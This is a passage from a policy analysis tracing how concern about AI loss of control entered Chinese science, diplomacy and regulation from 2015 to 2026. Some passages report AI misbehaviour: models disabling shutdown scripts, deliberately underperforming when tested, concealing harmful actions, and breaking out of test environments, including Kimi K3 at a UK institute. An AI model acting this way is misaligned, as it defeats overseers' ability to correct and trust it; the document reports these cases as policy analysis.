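Huang Tiejun published his article on the "superbrain" in *China Reading Weekly*, a newspaper about books, on 7 January 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in English the year before, but Huang could also have come across the subject in Chinese sources. In June 2014, a Chinese state science newspaper reported Stephen Hawking's warning on American television that AI might become a real danger in the fairly near future. The Chinese edition of a book by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil gave 2045 as the year computers would surpass people. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang's forecasts for AGI have stayed close to that year since 2015. This may be a coincidence. Huang also designs computers modelled on the brain, so he had a professional reason to ask how capable such a machine could become.

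He was slightly ahead of the public debate in China. A long American blog post about superintelligence appeared that January, and a Chinese translation spread widely on WeChat in February. By June, William Wang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had asked in a Chinese computing journal whether the "singularity", the predicted moment when machines overtake people, was science or junk science. Chinese readers were arguing about superintelligence three years before Benjamin Todd advised effective altruists not to rush to translate for them.

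Huang's 2015 article is better evidence of interest than of alarm, since he hoped the superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humans. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with Gao Wen and five others, is much closer to the anglophone network's argument and plainly draws on that network's work. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known American research agenda. It also recommends selecting an AGI's motivations, a method that Bostrom described and named in his book.

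But the paper also cited Chinese work, including Huang's 2015 article and a 2018 exchange in which Huang answered another Chinese computer scientist, Zhou Zhihua, about AGI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a project to advise on national strategy. The paper conceded that AGI safety had received little attention in China and recommended studying the foreign debate more closely.

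Gao's standing probably mattered more than the paper's argument. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the paper's claims were familiar abroad, but that Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials. Gao was not predicting imminent disaster, however, and in 2024 he still described AGI as a distant possibility.

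An AI security white paper from a leading official Chinese think tank, which DigiChina translated in February 2019, mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Hawking and Elon Musk. In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Party leaders had long wanted AI to be "controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control its own technology. The 2021 norms referred to human control of AI itself, which was an important change. They also predate the summits and safety institutes, which weakens the advantage account because a ministry had no invitation to win in 2021. But many governments were publishing AI principles at the time, and China may simply have wanted its own.

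The local-origin account is therefore mostly right about the timing. Nothing suggests that a foreign group recruited Huang or Gao, and both wrote for Chinese readers. But by the time they described the danger in detail, they were using Bostrom's ideas.

### The go-betweens

Other people made it their job to connect the two sides. The best known is Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, who had translated the OpenAI Charter into Chinese. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes him as a University of Hong Kong graduate and a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write Bengio's scientific report, studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University.

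Concordia's early work closely matched the carrier account. In the early 2020s it organised what it called China's first lecture series on AI alignment, with speakers including Tegmark and Paul Christiano, and translated English papers to attract an audience. One of its analysts said in February 2022 that many Chinese safety researchers worked on making models robust or understandable, and fewer on how to specify a system's goals, the problem that most worried the English-speaking network. The Tianxia ("all under heaven") Fellowship was also part of this early field-building, but its influence is hard to judge without a record of what its fellows did next.

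Concordia also carried information in the other direction. Ng told the Carnegie Council that after ChatGPT's release, influential people had presented AI as a zero-sum contest and assumed that China would do little about AI's risks. Concordia wrote its English reports and newsletter in response. They are among the most useful sources on the subject, but Concordia wants cooperation between China and the West and takes part in many of the events it covers. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Chinese AI*, though, Tse describes China's approach as pragmatic, with an emphasis on putting AI to use in the economy, and doesn't present the country as preoccupied with catastrophe.

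### A sceptic's claims, and what happened next

In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted in April 2023, the LessWrong user Lao Mein dismissed China's official statements as publicity and its safety community as mostly expatriates. Lao Mein called Concordia the only significant safety group and predicted that the field would be no further along in five years unless something changed.

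The picture changed within months, partly because Lao Mein had been looking at forums rather than the conferences that important people attended. In June 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day event on frontier AI safety, where some of China's most prominent computer scientists met Western colleagues. Several senior figures spoke publicly about the risks that year, including a former president of the technology company Baidu.

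Lao Mein had also mocked the idea that a scientist would approach a friend in the Politburo about treaties to limit AI. Gao had already briefed the Politburo, though there is no evidence that he mentioned catastrophic risk. The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, and its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Three months later Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed that session, warned publicly that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same, but scientists who hold this view can evidently brief China's top leaders.

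The doubts about official statements have proved better founded. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call for human control in October 2023, which gave the call much more authority than a single ministry could, but neither the initiative nor the earlier ministry text required companies to do anything.

Lao Mein was also right about who should make the case for AI safety. The post argued that the field should distance itself from effective altruism, which many Chinese people found naive, and that it lacked people who could move between Western safety circles and Chinese technical ones. The concern later spread mainly through eminent professors and a retired diplomat. Lao Mein's colleagues found the problem interesting and said they would consider working on it if a company paid well.

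Those professors still had few researchers to lead. A reader of Elmgren's 2026 essay searched a map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese work made up more than 10%. Most of the relevant clusters dealt with adversarial attacks or explaining a model's decisions. Even Huang's Beijing Academy, which had done much to bring people together, had produced little safety research.

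### Five dialogues between scientists

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met most regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The four founders were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua University. The founders of several leading AI start-ups studied in the selective undergraduate class he created there.

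The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* presents the meeting's statement and describes the research organisation FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which helped to organise the meeting. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists 19 participants, including Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi. Later statements were more specific, as their texts and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show.

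| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves unaided, seek power or deceive their creators |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international coordinating body, and proof from developers that their systems will not cross the red lines |
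| Shanghai, July 2025 | International cooperation on red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with testing before release under a legal compact |

A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proponents want prohibited everywhere. The Beijing statement named such lines, and the Venice statement proposed ways to enforce them. Developers would have to satisfy their own country's authorities. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also reproduces a suggestion that countries could deny market access to those that broke global standards.

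The meetings reached some people who were building the models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and his company joined the Seoul pledge two months later. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The dialogue may have influenced Zhipu, since the company joined the pledge after Zhang signed the statement, but a company already inclined to sign such commitments would also have been the most likely to send its chief executive.

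Ideas seem to have moved out of China as well. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a report on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. Two months later, the Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good". The phrase is common enough in diplomacy that the scientists in Venice could have found it elsewhere, but the overlap still fits poorly with a one-way flow of concepts from the West to China.

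By the London meeting, the emphasis had moved from loss of control to misuse. The meeting's statement warned that within a year, criminals or terrorists with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and treated loss of control as one of the wider risks ahead. Misuse was probably an easier basis for cooperation, because governments that disagree about whether AI will escape control can still agree on stopping criminals from shutting down their hospitals.

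The London participants also wanted developers to test models with dangerous cyber capabilities before release and, if necessary, delay them. This mattered most when a developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The request could hurt Chinese companies, since China has many of the leading developers that release weights. Yao and Zhang were at the meeting, whose participants drafted and signed the statement. That is some evidence of conviction, because scientists who were only performing for foreigners could have signed something safer.

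Foreign organisers still do much of the work of running the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum, which has received money from the Packard Foundation, ran the London meeting with an Oxford institute. But the Chinese participants have permanent posts at Chinese institutions and would keep their jobs if the dialogues ended, so they depend much less on foreign philanthropy than the groups in Latin America do.

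### The same few signatures

Chinese names, often the same ones, appear on many other foreign statements. Zeng signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. In a paper with Bengio and Hinton, Yao and Xue urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* carries the names of Yao, Zeng, Tse and Zhang Weiwen, a biosafety researcher at Tianjin University. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tse and Tang Jie among the initial supporters.

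Counting these signatures as separate pieces of evidence would overstate how widely the concern had spread. They show that a small group of well-placed people has held to it over several years and across different risks. That is a more useful finding than a long list of one-time signatories would be, because persistent supporters can build something.

A signature may still hide much disagreement. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he said the right response to danger was to speed up defences, and compared slowing AI down to blunting a spear instead of building a stronger shield. He had not withdrawn his support for the pause, and did not explain how the two positions fitted together.

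### How the safety association came about

Four members of this circle did the most to give China a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Yao was a respected scientist who was willing to speak bluntly. In July 2024 he told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue had access to policymakers and ran Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had led long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng was familiar with the United Nations and had told its Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes his remarks at length, and MIRI evidently hopes they will encourage an international agreement.

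Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, but for several months nothing suggested that China would follow their model. Then, at the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues, who reconstructed these events from interviews and Chinese documents, treat this as the first public sign of Chinese interest. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

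In July the Third Plenum, a meeting where Party leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan notes that the call appeared in a section on public safety, next to food, drugs and biological hazards, while content control came up elsewhere. But an official explainer gave employment and privacy as examples of the risks, and the plenum did not mention an institute. The call mattered to the advocates mainly because they could now present their project as a response to it.

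Several groups then tried to become that institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent China's national institute. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and he later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. People in the field argued about who should lead. Sheehan, writing at the time, pointed out that several parts of the Chinese state were also competing to lead on AI governance.

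The contest ended in a coalition. In October 2024, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared four months later, included four of the five, one of them through its parent university. The fifth, a national committee on technical standards, was not included. With a coalition, the government did not have to choose a winner, and every member could keep its own work.

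Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, hosted the launch alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Xue introduced the association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and that Yao described a growing number of Chinese technical safety teams. Fu made the same comparison with the foreign institutes at another event and in an English newspaper article. She had become the association's most visible advocate, but its website does not name her.

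### An institute with an English website

The association's eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government think tanks. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little record in AI safety but helps to run industry groups, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it might be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

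The association launched with an English-only website, no visible staff or budget, and different names in English and Chinese. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a research network. Zeng's English slide from the previous September had used the Chinese order, so somebody apparently reversed the English order before Paris.

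The English and Chinese versions of the launch document differ in similar ways. The English version mentions countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese version adds development. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning about such systems, without thresholds. These changes adjust how the concern would sound in China and make one proposal vaguer, but both versions include the catastrophic and existential risks, which there would have been most reason to leave out of a purely diplomatic document.

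The association's main activity since then was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it hosted the conference's first plenary session devoted to AI safety. At that session, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, reports that many in the audience were probably hearing about topics like the technical verification of agreements for the first time. Companies also renewed earlier safety commitments under the association's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was not among them.

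In October 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese website, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning body, had by then confirmed that the government supported the association. American policy had meanwhile made cooperation harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist. This was likely to make American researchers nervous about scientific conversations, though it did not forbid them.

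The association's members seem to depend on it less than it depends on them, and its leaders have continued to work abroad under their own names. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee for a research exchange that met in Singapore in May 2026. Five of the 14 came from Chinese organisations. Three of those five, Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen, are leaders of the association, but the list gives their universities and laboratories as their affiliations.

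### Two sets of motives

There is fairly good evidence of the leaders' conviction. Yao began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020, when it brought him no obvious advantage, and he became more insistent after ChatGPT. People at the two institutes he leads also research the problem, which would hardly be necessary if he only wanted invitations to London. In March 2025 a team with members from both institutes reported 14,400 simulated decisions by 12 language models in situations such as war. Many models chose harmful actions without being told to and then tried to conceal them, and this behavior was often worse in models that reasoned better.

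Prestige may also have mattered, since the association raised the profile of people who were already influential. But prestige probably motivates some signatories in California too, and that does not mean they are insincere.

The state's motives look different. Sheehan observes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making. The Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on China, so signing it was an easy way to stay in the discussions. Beijing sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit and a vice premier to Paris, where catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject. DeepSeek had just impressed the world, which gave China more reason to show off in Paris, but a government driven mainly by fear of catastrophe would not obviously have sent its higher-ranking delegation there.

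Senior officials have used stronger language than diplomacy required. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that uncontrolled competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Chinese leaders rarely use the term for a specific risk, and Concordia AI notes that its earlier uses in finance tended to accompany real action. But Ding was speaking to foreigners, and a warning against competition suits a country that objects to American export controls.

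Some insiders share the outsiders' doubts about so much agreement. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay from Fu's own research centre at Tsinghua, Dong (2025) describes scientists and officials from many countries nodding gravely at a speech by Hinton in Shanghai, and argues that the apparent consensus hides a paradox.

Most likely, the scientists were worried, the state wanted to be represented, and an outward-facing association suited both. It gave Yao and Xue an official platform and gave Beijing respected people to send abroad, without slowing Chinese developers. Whether the two motives stay compatible depends on what the scientists ask for next. DeepSeek's success made the government keener on rapid development, but it also made the first serious accident more likely to involve a Chinese model used by Chinese citizens. A foreign model blocked by the country's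 internet controls would be less likely to cause such an accident. By October 2025 the association had not been given a domestic role, such as testing Chinese models itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest would regard such a role as much stronger evidence that the leadership was concerned.

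## China since 2024: how the concern entered official rules

China's safety association mainly addressed foreigners, so what Chinese regulators wrote for domestic companies is a better guide to official thinking. In September 2024, five months before the association's launch, a government standards committee published a document warning that a future AI might seek power and compete with people for control. The committee has since published two more versions, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly called for measures against loss of control. But the rules that Chinese developers must obey still mostly cover the content their models produce.

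### What anquan covers

Chinese regulators approach AI as a matter of *anquan* (安全), a word that means both safety and security. An official who calls for *anquan* may want a model that obeys its operator, a network that hackers cannot enter, or a society without unrest.

Concern about political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser reasons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees the content rules, the registration of algorithms and the security assessments. A company that breaks the content rules can put its future business at risk, so breaking them is a more immediate worry for its managers than an AI that escapes control.

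Officials also have to promote AI. The standard formula gives "equal weight" to development and safety, and Xi has compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In practice, development gets slightly more weight. The 2026 version of the safety framework calls innovation and development the "first task" in the same sentence as the formula. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government wants adoption of AI agents and the latest smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A regulator who wanted to hold back an agent would therefore be working against a national target.

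### Three versions of one framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework brought concern about loss of control into this system. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC supervises, has released a version each September during China's cybersecurity week.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
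| Who organised the drafting | TC260 | The national computer emergency response centre | TC260 |
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same danger could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Some models have already deceived testers or resisted shutdown |
| Main addition | A first official list of AI risks | A principle of preventing loss of control, and emergency stops | A risk-management framework for AI agents |

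Version 1.0 of the framework listed the takeover scenario among "derivative" risks, the indirect effects of AI on society, alongside job losses and data centres' electricity use. It said only that the scenario could not be ruled out. Even so, Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework covered frontier risks substantially.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework makes "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle. It also recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. To limit misuse, it proposes removing sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training material.

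Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote in an official commentary that the new version of the framework brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" in another commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reported that Wang described the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The Chinese word *anquan* covers everything on that list, which English would split between "safety" and "security".

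TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a more immediate danger than earlier versions did. It still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it adds unexpected behaviour to the risks inherent in models themselves. The new entry covers models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. An accompanying box describes reported cases in which some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, others deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of test environments into real systems.

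The preface adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It also calls for research towards shared norms on "catastrophic risks". This is much closer to the anglophone network's argument than anything in China's 2021 ethical norms, which simply called for human control.

Many of the organisations that would have to apply the framework helped to write it. Version 2.0's acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, leading universities and the main government-linked technical institutes. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies close to the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, among the drafters of version 3.0. Some of the warnings about AI seeking power therefore come from the institutions that manage China's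 internet controls.

None of the framework's three versions is binding on developers. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, says version 3.0 "is not mandatory" but gives regulators a benchmark. The framework may also be a substitute for legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC became cautious about new binding rules after 2023 and uses the annual updates to keep its influence.

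Standards can still follow quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI noted that plans from early 2025 included frontier risks. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the standards in effect by October 2025 included ones on labelling AI-generated content, which suited the older priority of controlling information.

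Sheehan and Singer use this record to argue that the framework is mainly for domestic readers. The official English translation and the references to Xi's global initiative suggest that it also has a diplomatic purpose. But the committee released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting in New York where China promoted a different AI initiative. If the government had wanted only foreign approval, it would probably have waited to release the framework at that meeting.

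Other official experts gave loss of control a lower priority. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated loss of control over AGI as very severe but unlikely soon, and so a "medium-low priority", below leaks of data from chatbots. CAICT still recommended monitoring and technical preparation. The incidents in version 3.0 have since made it harder to defend the view that loss of control is unlikely soon.

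### Which measures bind a developer?

Seventeen companies voluntarily signed China's domestic safety commitments. The alliance behind the commitments answers to the industry ministry, and CAICT helps run them, so Chinese companies may find them harder to ignore than the pledge foreign governments arranged in Seoul. But the commitments don't let outsiders check what signatories do. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek, an early signatory, tests its models for frontier risks and keeps the results to itself.

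The guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are more specific. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the CAC issued them jointly with other bodies. Developers are to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, while users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a danger alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. Given the other dangers listed, the phrase seems to refer more to an agent that malfunctions during a task than to one that permanently escapes human authority, although a reliable way to stop the agent would help with both.

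These guidelines are the closest China has come to telling developers what to do about loss of control. AsiaOne describes them as requirements but mentions no penalties, and guidelines normally rank below regulations in China. The CAC could give them force indirectly by asking about them in its security assessments.

Xi gave the concern its highest endorsement on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly people had to improve measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati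 of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had spoken of loss of control over future technologies in general.

The speech put no duty on any company, but it affected what officials wrote next. Two months later, version 3.0 repeated Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring and human control word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. That principle was already in version 2.0, ten months before the speech, so the phrase "loss of control" appeared in a technical document before Xi used it. His use of the phrase made it politically safer for the technical committee to expand on it. This sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese experts only repeat what the leadership has told them, though it doesn't prove that they persuaded Xi, who may have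 had other advisers or read about the summer's incidents.

A law on AI could make some of this compulsory, but China does not have one. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. In 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating "research" into broader legislation. The drafts that *AI Safety in China* covered that October came from experts.

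Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the earlier model laws, has proposed the strongest measure: giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

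### Tests and their results

Meanwhile, some Chinese organisations have begun measuring AI risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

The evaluators compare a model's results in each area with two thresholds, a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks an intolerable risk. A model below both is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should add safeguards and restrict its use, and if it also crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. When the researchers tested recent models in 2025, some crossed a yellow line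 but none crossed a red line.

The framework defines how much danger should stop a release, a question ministers at the Seoul summit left open, but it applies only to those who choose to use it. The Shanghai laboratory builds frontier models itself, which gives it the skill to test them but also a possible conflict of interest. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a rival's model before release, or that its results affect regulatory approval.

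Concordia also runs a platform that monitors models from Chinese and American developers. It calculates a risk index for each model in four fields: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The first report covered the year to the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index reached by any model rose over that year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model in each field, so they don't show how much the average model's risk changed. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later declined.

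The 2026 results were more worrying. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August figures may not be comparable with those from 2025, because Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July and new tests alone can change an index. Still, Chinese developers seem to have worked harder on stopping criminals from using their models than on making the models controllable, as one would expect when the policy debate treated loss of control as a problem for later.

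CAICT's own tests were narrower and covered only misuse. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. It is a good sign of independence that a state think tank published unflattering findings about well-known Chinese companies. But CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations generally focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws and values, and less on frontier risks.

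### The first delayed release

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. In the meantime, it offered to let open-source maintainers scan their code for bugs with a GLM model.

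Z.ai publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had done so before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Four months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in London had asked developers to do almost exactly this. The head of Z.ai had signed an earlier statement from the same series of dialogues, so the scientists may have had some influence on the decision.

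Z.ai may also have had a commercial reason for the delay. A company that has not released its model's weights can charge for access to the model, and eWeek quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who called Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable". The delay addressed hacking by people rather than a model escaping control. Still, open release is central to how Chinese developers compete abroad, and Z.ai postponed it without any known order from a regulator.

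The case of Moonshot, another Chinese developer, is less reassuring. It launched Kimi K3 in July, and in August the model got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Finding this after the launch is late for a model with open weights. By October, according to Concordia, Moonshot had taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks.

### Localisation, or a new name for control?

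People who attended the same conference in Shanghai reported different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing with Triolo, found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety in practice as security and control of information, and the laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control. Triolo called Xi's remarks "groundbreaking" and described a maturing network of institutes in Shanghai and Beijing that test models and study catastrophic risk.

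Graylin's and Triolo's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mainly describing research institutes. The institutes have expertise but not the regulators' power, so a company can follow the regulators' rules without meeting the institutes' standards.

Lee takes the sceptical argument further. She sees the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between speed and the Party's control of information and society. She asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, and warns that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies include stronger Party leadership and tighter management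 of online information.

Rivalry with the United States also shapes the language. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0, which accepts that AI might escape control. The same day, the foreign ministry rejected Dario Amodei's proposal to reduce that risk by slowing down frontier AI as "fearmongering". *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) interprets Beijing's position as a demand for an equal say in setting standards. Amodei had described the race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments, so China had reasons to object that had little to do with the risk itself. Version 3.0 also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. English-speaking safety researchers would be unlikely to group export controls with deceptive models, but in Chinese both are threats to *anquan*.

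A government preoccupied with control can sincerely fear losing it, and Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control and therefore the Party's. On this view, the concern took hold in China partly because officials could attach it to something they already cared about, which is close to what Acharya means by localisation. The core idea that very capable systems could cause mass harm survives in all three versions of the framework and is clearer in the third than in the first. The localisation reading is therefore convincing for the official texts, but much weaker for regulation, where content is still the priority.

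What developers and regulators do next should help to decide between the two readings. The most useful thing a Chinese company could do would be to publish its tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, including any bad results, before it released a model. That would go beyond what Chinese rules require. If Chinese companies didn't do this, China would still not be far behind other countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

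Delayed releases are useful evidence of concern about catastrophe if the reason for the delay is clear. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that Beijing's greater willingness to slow model releases makes sense for a government that expects to compete for a decade over whose technology the developing world uses. That explanation has little to do with catastrophe. The export controls on AI technology that China announced in October 2026 are similarly ambiguous, because a state may restrict a model out of fear of what it can do or to keep rivals from obtaining it. A delay over a failed control test, for a model with no obvious military or commercial secrets, would be better evidence.

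A penalty would be even stronger evidence, since the government would be acting against one of its own companies. The duties Chinese regulators can already enforce mainly concern content. To punish a developer whose agent ignored a command to stop, they would probably need the AI law or a binding technical standard on agents, and China had adopted neither when it released version 3.0.

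## Japan and South Korea: public bodies with little catastrophic focus, and a law with a threshold

Unlike China so far, South Korea has a law that places safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Japan's AI law contains no penalties, although a government working group proposed some in November 2026. Japan and South Korea otherwise look similar. Both opened safety institutes in 2024, joined the international network of institutes and signed both texts at the Seoul summit. But in Japan the people most worried about catastrophic AI are mainly volunteers outside the institute, and they have very little money.

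### A conference in Tokyo and what came of it

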